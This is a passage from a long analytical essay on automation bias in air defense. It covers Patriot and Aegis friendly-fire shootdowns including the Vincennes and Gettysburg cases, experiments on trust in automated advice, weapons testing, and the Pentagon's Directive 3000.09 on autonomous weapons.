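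This could explain part of the difference between the two groups, though in the researchers' model, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. It also complicates Holbrook's result, because participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and deferring to it would have been sensible if they had been right. Their mistake was to rate it so highly with no evidence of its accuracy.

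*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two philosophical views of bias. On the first, a bias is a shortcut for coping with uncertainty and is neither good nor bad in itself, which suits an explanation of how operators save effort. On the second, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. This view is better suited to deciding whether an operator did wrong.

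They also argue that an operator shows automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output was available to them. An operator who doesn't check that evidence shows what they call weak automation bias, a form of negligence. One who sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway shows strong automation bias, which gives the machine unwarranted authority. An error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias.

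Jovchevski and colleagues give the Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias, but the Tornado shootdown hardly meets their own test, because the crew had so little contrary evidence available. The Hornet shootdown looks like weak automation bias, if there was time to check the information that the operator had not been monitoring. The false tracks of the previous weeks gave the soldiers a reason to doubt the display in general, and so to check, but did not show that this particular track was false.

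Most experiments avoid this difficulty by putting the contrary evidence on the screen. Even then, researchers cannot tell from a count of wrong answers which people never looked at the evidence and which looked but deferred to the automation. The two groups need different remedies. A better display may help people who didn't look, while those who deferred may need a reason to trust their own judgment.

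### From the laboratory to the control station

Researchers disagree about how much automation bias affects experts at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own field. Trained crews may therefore be less prone to it, but the pilots who shut down their engines were also experts doing a familiar job.

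Respondents in the airplane surveys gave an answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot operator with automatic identification sees the computer's label from the start and may never form a separate opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they receive a recommendation could reduce overtrust. If so, the surveys may underestimate how often Patriot operators would err, because the control station lacks this safeguard.

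The experiments were also much shorter than a Patriot operator's shift. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Skitka's students worked for about an hour. Patriot shifts are mostly uneventful, but an operator may then have to decide within a minute. Survey respondents also decided quickly, at 7 to 10 seconds per picture, but without the long wait beforehand. Half of the advice they received was wrong by design, so they saw far more errors than an operator normally would. Given Lyell and Coiera's finding, an operator used to a consistently accurate system might check its advice less.

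No lives are at stake in an experiment, and it is hard to predict how that affects the results. Fear of killing friendly forces could make a crew more careful, while fear of an incoming missile could make it fire sooner. In Holbrook's simulation, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, even though the deaths were imaginary. But unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, they had no reason to fear for their own lives.

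The survey differs most from automatic mode in what happens when a person does nothing. A respondent who ignores the adviser keeps the original answer, while an operator who does nothing allows the launch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin could not measure errors of omission because of how they designed the task. They cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. If operators feel the same way, they may be more willing to let a doubtful launch proceed than to start one themselves. None of these target-identification experiments tested this by asking one group whether to approve a launch and another whether to stop one.

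Tests with real operators have been small. In *Naval operations room director team structure for employing advanced threat evaluation*, Ho had four two-person Canadian naval teams run simulated missions with automation that evaluated threats and assigned weapons. The study compared ways of dividing the work within each team, not how often the teams accepted a wrong recommendation.

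## What errors by crews firing manually show

Mistaken shootdowns can still happen when a person must order each shot. Two captains of Aegis cruisers mistakenly gave the order to fire. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2024 the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route took it toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

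Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His report and two senior commanders' reviews of it make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar track, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses.

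| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3 only, which airliners use | Also a Mode 2 reply, which only military aircraft give |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its center | Turning into an attack position |

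The error began with the IFF reply. An operator had labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. The identification supervisor then challenged it with a separate IFF unit that accepted replies only from a chosen area. That area did not move with the track, and the supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Weather that day was carrying signals unusually far, and the unit picked up a Mode 2 reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. Iranian F-14s used the same code, so the supervisor announced a possible F-14. Aegis never attached the Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track.

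Another sailor then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens that the captain and senior officers watched. Nothing about the label showed that the evidence for it was poor.

The crew had some chances to correct the error. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the airliner was late. One officer jumped up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

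The ship also broadcast repeated warnings, and the crew took the lack of an answer as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and two air traffic controllers to monitor the emergency frequency. He also found that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, so even a pilot who heard one might not have known it was for him.

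### Why the crew reported a descent

Rogers had asked for permission to fire on the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, but he held off when it reached that distance because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. As it passed 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that it was losing altitude. Investigators have offered three explanations for this report, which contradicted the coordinator's own console.

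Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain the error. Once the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted information that did not fit. The conditions make this plausible. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the captain's team was turning the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment to the floor. By the end the coordinator was reportedly yelling. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and their explanation would fit almost any mistaken report made under fire. Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have played a major role".

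Poor display design is easier to document. The large screens showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. An officer had to look down at a small text readout for the altitude and compare successive numbers to see whether it was changing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have swapped altitude and range, or called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes. The coordinator's memory of the launch is consistent with a swap. He recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles, but the tapes put it at nearly 13,000 feet and 10 miles.

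Wrong readings may also have come from a reused track number. According to the timeline, the ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474, which soon changed to 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 was assigned to a different aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that track for five seconds. An operator who entered the old number could have read out that aircraft's data as the airliner's, which would account for the reported 445 knots. This is only a conjecture, because Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the new number but his published opinions do not mention the old one.

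The remaining explanation is that people had the correct data and did not use it. In its radio warnings, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, although it addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter in some of them. The senior air warfare officer, sitting beside Rogers, had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

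General George Crist, the head of Central Command, gave that officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that nobody can double-check every report in a battle, and the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn. Still, Crowe agreed that a senior air warfare officer should confirm important reports, especially those that change the crew's understanding of the situation just before a launch. He also recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

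The limits of the display and the unused readout are documented, while the effect of stress is inferred. The three could also have combined. A crew that expected an attack had little reason to doubt a report of a descent, and they could not have checked it on the screen they were watching.

### Whether correct information would have saved the airliner

The commanders also disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Even without the F-14 label, the track would have been "assumed hostile", and it was approaching the ship from a military airfield without answering warnings. An attacker could also use Mode 3 or fly down an airway. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information.

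A second American warship, the USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors recalled identifying the track as a commercial flight. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, even though the *Vincennes* had reported it as an F-14. He considered how close it would pass, how little an F-14 could do to a ship, its lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. This suggests that a crew could reach the right decision with the evidence available. But the airliner was not flying toward the *Sides*, and its captain was not also running a gun battle.

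An automatic rule might not have fired on the airliner. The invented Aegis rule described earlier required a track to be below 1,000 meters, closing at more than 200 meters per second and not answering IFF. At launch the airliner was at about 3,950 meters, flying at 198 meters per second and answering in Mode 3, so it met none of the three conditions, though it only narrowly missed the one for speed. A rule that fired at any approaching track labeled "assumed enemy" could have killed the passengers sooner. The public version of the investigation omits the ship's actual doctrine settings, but it shows that the one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

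In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognize this. Crowe's review contradicts the first claim. He wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". The system had measured the climb and recorded the civilian IFF mode, but it had not classified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew therefore did not overrule a machine's advice, unlike people in experiments on algorithm aversion. They accepted one another's conclusions without comparing them with the system's measurements.

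### The *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was helping to defend the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and both survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times reported that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

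The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. By then several problems had left the crew with a poor picture of the sky:

- The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. It had failed for about three hours that evening.
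- The ship's IFF system failed intermittently. Sometimes it showed old data or did not match replies to the right tracks.
- The crew had restricted the main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble of its own.

The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the cruiser's combat information center while the jets were returning. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

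Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." As word spread that the cruiser might be firing at friendly jets, the carrier group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order would probably have come too late for the first jet, though it might have prevented the second launch. TWZ also reported that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so an earlier order might not have worked.

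Investigators blamed the cruiser's captain most. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it by all the information available to the captain, whereas in 1988 Fogarty had judged Rogers mainly by the information Rogers had used, and had found his decision prudent. Rogers might have been judged more harshly by the later standard, because a readout near his seat showed the airliner climbing.

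### Trusting a label when a person fires

Breaking Defense reported that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. This can happen even when a crew fires manually, because the person deciding whether to fire must also identify the target, and on a ship at night most of the evidence comes from a screen.

The crew of the *Gettysburg* relied partly on the lack of an IFF reply. A crew that believes its IFF works will treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence that a track is hostile. As an invented example, suppose a working IFF system misses one friendly aircraft in 100, and a missile never replies. The lack of a reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault makes the system miss half of all friendly aircraft, it is only twice as likely.

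Suppose there are also ten friendly jets in the area for each missile. A crew unaware of the fault would estimate a 91 percent chance that a silent track is a missile, when the actual chance is 17 percent. Requiring the captain's approval does not correct the error, because the captain has the same false belief. An automatic rule with a "no IFF reply" condition would also have the wrong input. A minimum-speed condition might have spared jets that were slowing to land, but the published accounts do not give their speeds.

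Link 16 should have given the crew a second way to recognize the jets. With both Link 16 and IFF failing, the crew could have mistaken the two faults for separate evidence that the jets were hostile. A warning beside each label that IFF was unreliable might have helped, although an intermittent fault is harder for the ship to detect.

The error seems to fit the earlier description of weak automation bias, since the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. But they redacted much of the detail, and it is unclear how many of those points the people on watch could have seen in time, or whether a sailor or the computer first labeled the jets as missiles.

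Part of the fault lay in software that other ships also used. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. TWZ reported that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention the software. The causes it lists are too little training with the group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

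Both explanations have some support. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and only the *Gettysburg* is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet. Software that many ships shared can't by itself explain why this crew fired. But other crews may not have had jets returning during an attack while Link 16 was failing, so their records do not show that better training would have been enough.

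### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

People can be quick to blame automation before they know who fired, as happened after three American F-15Es were lost in March 2026. CENTCOM first attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without specifying whether the missiles had come from the ground or from an aircraft. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. A commentary in New Lines Magazine described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the generally accepted cause, then discussed the Patriot's software.

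By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three F-15Es, citing three people familiar with the early findings. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* repeated the account and noted that Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) described footage that seemed to show the F/A-18 firing from close enough for its pilot to see the target. Nobody had confirmed that the video was real.

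Neither government appears to have published a finding on who fired or why. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the research service of the U.S. Congress counted the three jets as losses to friendly fire. The count confirms friendly fire but does not identify the weapon. If the press reports are right, a pilot made the mistake and Patriot's automatic mode was not involved. The pilot may have relied on a wrong label from a radar, an IFF set or a controller.

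The cause of the F-16 loss near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026 is also unsettled. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that a full investigation was under way and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. For now, neither loss is good evidence for or against automatic firing.

### Did the Army favor the machine and the Navy its people?

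Kahn and colleagues, writing for a research center at Georgetown University, used Patriot and Aegis to argue that two organizations can run similar machines very differently. They point to the Army's automatic default and rote training, described earlier. The Navy, they say, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them not to take equipment such as IFF for granted. On this account, the Patriot crews involved in the shootdowns trusted their machine too much, while the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use a machine that was working.

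The Army's own guidance and later reviews support the description of the Army well. The evidence about the Navy is weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, which cannot show what the Navy had taught the *Vincennes* crew by 1988. The Navy may have written the manual's warning about IFF partly because of that year's shootdown.

The contrast is also less sharp in the actual incidents. Kahn and colleagues themselves write that a person confirmed the shot in some of the Patriot incidents. The *Gettysburg* fired a month after they published their comparison, and the Navy's investigators found that people had relied too much on the ship's technology. Training sailors to question equipment evidently does not always prevent a crew from trusting a failing IFF system.

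Even if the Army and Navy did lean in opposite directions, comparing them could not show which approach is safer, because they faced different threats, in different wars, with crews of different sizes. The number of deaths cannot show this either, since an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. Kahn and colleagues conclude more cautiously that either approach can fail, which a single failure of each is enough to show.

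### What so few cases can support

The *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* shootdowns show that requiring a person to order the shot does not reliably prevent mistakes. The *Vincennes* crew did not use correct measurements that were in the ship's computer, and the *Gettysburg* crew did not know that their system had given them bad information. Both crews fired manually, so turning off automatic fire would not have prevented either shootdown.

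These cases do not show that manual fire is as dangerous as automatic fire, because crews may fire manually much more often. If people order 95 percent of all shots and both methods have the same error rate per shot, 95 percent of mistaken shots will be manual. Public records do not show what share of shots people actually order.

They also leave out most of the mistakes that people avoided. Shootdowns are investigated, but a crew that looks again and holds fire may leave no public record. Fogarty's report gives a rare partial count of radio challenges by American ships in the region. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, they challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July. Crews were evidently leaving nearly all airliners alone, but the figures do not show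 how often a crew came close to firing at one.

Comparing manual and automatic firing properly would require a lot of data. Suppose crews wrongly fire at one doubtful track in 1,000 and an automatic rule does so at one in 2,000. Researchers would need about 47,000 doubtful tracks under each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No war produces that many well-documented cases, but simulators could.

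Navies could learn more from real operations by recording near misses as carefully as shootdowns. The *Gettysburg* targeted the third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, and the public learned of this near miss only because the Navy was investigating the loss of the first jet.

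## How firing rules are tested and approved

Before a system reaches a crew, testers can give it thousands of doubtful tracks whose true identity they know. Verification checks whether the software does what its specification requires, and validation checks whether the specification suits the job. The invented Aegis rule would pass verification easily. Its four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, only one of which should lead to a launch. Testers could try all 16, along with tracks just inside and just outside each limit. But the rule would still fire at the friendly fighter with the dead transponder. Only validation could expose that problem, provided someone thought to include such a fighter in the tests.

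A test also has to be large to show that an error is rare. If a system handles *n* independent friendly flights without a mistake, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that handled 1,000 simulated flights without a mistake could still make about 123 mistaken engagements in a campaign of 41,000 flights. A system with Patriot's actual error rate in 2003, two in 41,000, would pass that test without a mistake about 95 percent of the time. To show that a system met the earlier target of one error in 410,000, testers would need about 1.2 million flights without a mistake.

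Testers can do much better by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose that one flight in a hundred does not answer IFF, and that both mistakes in 41,000 flights occur among the 410 silent ones. The error rate for silent flights is then one in 205, and a test with 600 of them has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one mistake. But this works only if the testers already know that silence is dangerous. They would have been less likely to think of the radar interference that may have created a false track before the Hornet shootdown.

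### What the Pentagon's testers found

Flight tests, in which a battery fires real interceptors, mainly measure whether the interceptors hit. The Army ran five in the period covered by DOT&E's 2005 report on Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. Three succeeded. In another, the battery fired an extra missile because the system falsely indicated a failed launch, and all three missiles missed. Each test had one or two targets, and DOT&E didn't mention any friendly aircraft.

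DOT&E wrote that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators that could load Patriot with "tactically representative types and numbers of targets - including friendly aircraft". These simulators feed artificial tracks to real Patriot equipment. DOT&E wanted the Army to field one or two more as soon as possible, partly to reduce the chance of undiscovered problems. It also recommended testing Patriot during joint and allied exercises with many aircraft of different types. Exercises can include problems that a simulator's designers may leave out, such as a transponder that fails without warning.

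Eleven years later, the Army had still not satisfied the recommendation about exercises. DOT&E's *Patriot* report for fiscal year 2016 said that eight of 23 recommendations, including this one, remained open. In six flight tests that year, Patriot interceptors destroyed all nine targets: five short-range ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and one aircraft. All nine were meant to be shot down, so the tests provided evidence about misses but not about false alarms.

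In ground tests with mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always detect or classify targets properly, and sometimes selected the wrong kind of interceptor. The Army had meant its new software to improve IFF and reduce false tracks, but the system sent too many IFF challenges and seemed to perform worse at IFF than the previous version. The Army changed the software again and planned to check the correction in the next test.

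DOT&E also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of missile Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for 13 years earlier. The Army had postponed that test to 2021 because it had no suitable target. Without it, engineers have less evidence about whether their simulated missiles behave like real ones, and they need that evidence to set criteria that exclude a descending jet.

DOT&E also reported that, in user tests of three successive software versions, crews had been inadequately trained for complex engagements. It asked the Army to test crews with a realistic range of skill and to launch targets without warning at some point in a long period. A crew that knows an attack is due in a few minutes does not face the long wait that makes monitoring difficult. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a similar weakness in early tests of Aegis, where crews could work out roughly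 when a test threat would come, from where, and of what type.

### Why known faults can survive testing

Tests prevent accidents only if someone acts on the results, and Ding, a political scientist, argues that the way the American military buys software makes this difficult. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials and a contractor settle the requirements, then design, build, test and field the system in that order. Its future operators have little influence until the tests near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. According to Ding, this delay leads to awkward displays, known faults that go unfixed, and weaknesses that nobody discovers because developers do not know how crews will use the system.

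Patriot provides examples of all of these. Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. In 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because its tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists had written a correction but did not prioritize it because they doubted crews would leave the computer on that long.

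Hawley said the Army had left classification errors uncorrected, and these included the one that killed the Tornado's crew. Testing had already revealed this error. Ding cites Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, as reporting that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis, argued in the 1970s that the display should show how fast a track's altitude was changing. The *Vincennes* crew later had to work that out by comparing numbers. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software specification with the developers in one meeting of a few hours.

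Ding contrasts this explanation with two better-known theories. According to normal accidents theory, disasters are unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and in ways nobody can fully foresee. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" reply that some institutions run dangerous technology safely for years because they have experienced operators and are committed to learning from failure.

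| Explanation | Where the trouble starts | What fits it in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Unforeseen interactions between parts | The false tracks linked to the Hornet shootdown |
| Organizational culture | Training and habits after the system enters service | Inexperienced crews who relied on the computer |
| Slow feedback | Contracts and design decisions years earlier | Known faults in IFF and in classifying aircraft |

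The known faults are Ding's best evidence, because complexity cannot explain why people left a problem in place after finding it. Culture might explain it, however, since an army determined to learn from its failures could have acted on the test results even under the waterfall method. Much of the Patriot evidence also comes from Hawley, so it adds less independent support than it seems to.

Ding's choice of cases also limits the argument. Three of the four are accidents, and the same method of development also produced Patriot's nine successful engagements. The fourth case is Air Force software that planned flights for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its developers worked closely with users and made repairs within 12 hours when the number of flights overloaded it. This shows that quick feedback can help, but an error in a flight plan is usually easier to correct than a missile launch.

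Each software release can break something that worked before, as Patriot's new IFF software did. A developer who releases software more often therefore has to repeat the safety tests more often.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to Lawfare, it bans no particular type of weapon, but determines which ones need an extra level of review. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes systems that an operator can override, so it appears to cover Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, and Aegis when Auto-Special is active.

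All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. They must also go through verification, validation and realistic operational testing. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and will keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior.

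The directive requires realistic enemies but does not mention realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, which DOT&E did mention for Patriot. Testers could infer that requirement from the phrase "realistic operational environments" and from the aim of reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive does not give a number for "acceptable". It assigns a senior research official to oversee the development of minimum standards for risk and reliability.

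The rules for displays and controls are more specific. Displays and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. They must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These rules address some of the mistakes in the earlier cases. A display that met them should have warned the tactical director in 2003 that readying the launchers would let the system fire. It should also have told the *Gettysburg* crew that IFF was failing, if the ship could detect the fault. The interface rules do not specifically require a display to show how strong the evidence for a label is. A separate provision calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can examine and explain, but an operator with one minute to decide has little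 time to examine them.

### The exemption for supervised defenses

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. In the first review, they check that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". A defensive system is exempt from both reviews if its intended use meets all of these conditions:

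- It is "operator-supervised", meaning that its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", which are equipment rather than people.
- It provides "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It is for either "static defense of installations with personnel" or defense of "platforms with onboard personnel", such as ships. In both cases, the weapon can be elsewhere on a network.

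Another clause exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for testing, displays and legal review, and officials are supposed to document why a system qualifies.

Phalanx on a crewed ship clearly fits. The word "local" is harder to apply to a cruiser's long-range missiles, because the Department of Defense did not specify a distance. A Patriot battery at an air base also fits, but the batteries that moved up to the Karbala Gap were protecting an advancing army, and it is debatable whether a field position is an "installation".

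The directive does not explain the exemption. DefenseScoop (2023) described the exempt technologies as "more defensive in nature". The conditions for the exemption suggest further reasons: an attack may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, people may die if the defense fails, the intended target is equipment, and an operator can stop a mistake.

The 2003 shootdowns cast doubt on some of this reasoning. Soldiers were supervising Patriot, and it was defending people against what seemed to be urgent missile attacks. The conditions do not cover how many friendly aircraft are nearby, how reliably the system identifies them, or whether the operator has enough time and information to intervene. In the Hornet's case, the operator may have had only seconds. The limit to "materiel targets" did not protect the pilot either, because a fighter is equipment even when someone is flying it.

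It is less certain that a senior review would have prevented the shootdowns. If a person fired at the Tornado, as seems likely, a review focused on automatic fire might have missed the problem. Tests and exercises had already revealed Patriot's faults in classification and IFF. But the officials who approve a system for fielding must verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that someone is watching for changes that could cause failures. They could have refused approval until the Army fixed the known faults. The exemption removes this check for the type of system with the best-documented record of such errors.

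Systems outside the exemption can also skip the review if the deputy secretary of defense waives it because of urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, cites the rapid development of AI as the reason for the annual reviews. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), published that summer, still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version or, if so, whether it keeps the exemption.

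Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Even a small change could matter. For example, if "operator-supervised" required a realistic chance to stop a mistaken shot, Patriot's makers would have to show how long a trained crew takes to stop one.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help in cases like the Hornet's, where none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. According to Liang, the Senate draft would give DOT&E a central role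 in testing, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon was also trying to approve some defensive weapons faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a September memo told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memo covers bases and other sites in the United States, where most aircraft overhead are presumably harmless. A delay can leave a base undefended, but a hurried safety review could miss a fault that endangers those aircraft. The memo also puts one task force in charge of keeping shared hazard assessments and technical data. Reusing them could save time without skipping a check, as long as the weapons and their surroundings are similar enough.

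### A precedent or a warning

The exemption in effect treats supervised air defense as an accepted use of autonomy. The American Mind's essay takes a similar view, proposing the air defense control orders as a model for all autonomous weapons. The argument for this is that commanders already know how to restrict air defense systems by place, target and level of threat, and that these systems follow explicit rules, which ARI noted are easier to trace than machine learning.

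Others see the same systems mainly as a warning. Jovchevski and colleagues use the Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias, and Ding argues that military AI could inherit the problems of older software. If crews misunderstood a system that followed written rules, they may find it even harder to judge one that learned its rules from data.

Decades of use are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, because without usage records, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from the few known accidents. A ship's gun that fires at sea-skimming missiles within a mile is a better precedent for other short-range defenses than for a weapon that searches a wide area.

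The disagreement also affects treaty proposals. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), dozens of countries have expressed interest in a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and regulate the rest. Existing air defenses target equipment, so their status would depend largely on what counts as meaningful control. A veto may qualify if the operator has a minute and an independent source of information, but it is much harder to defend if the operator has a few seconds and only the computer's label.

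### When a crew changes a setting

Formal tests can cover only some of the settings that crews may later use. Ten doctrine statements that a crew can switch on or off separately allow 1,024 combinations, and changing speed or altitude limits adds more.

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests for "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing, to the extent that DOT&E directs. It also provides for testing each new or revised "operating state", which it defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A broad reading of this definition could include a new altitude limit. Under a narrower reading, changing a setting is normal use of a system that has already passed its tests. The narrower reading is more practical, because a ship's crew cannot wait for testers each time it enters a new strait. The directive does not mention settings that crews enter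 themselves, so it does not settle which reading is correct.

On the narrower reading, the remaining checks are mostly duties assigned to people. Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and training, and need approval to use it outside the exemption's conditions. Operators must follow the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. The services must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. This matters even if nobody adjusts a setting, because the mix of friendly aircraft and threats can change.

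Designers can also limit what crews can change. Patriot's three sets of identification scores were fixed, for example, so testers could examine each one in advance. But a crew may then be unable to correct a bad rule. If McCarthy is right that the battery could have narrowed its criteria for anti-radiation missiles after a radio call, a change in the field might have saved the Tornado.

A sensible procedure could treat tightening a rule differently from loosening it. Adding a condition cannot increase false alarms, so the main check is whether it would let attackers through. Removing a condition or widening a limit can endanger friendly aircraft, so it could require approval from someone outside the watch team.

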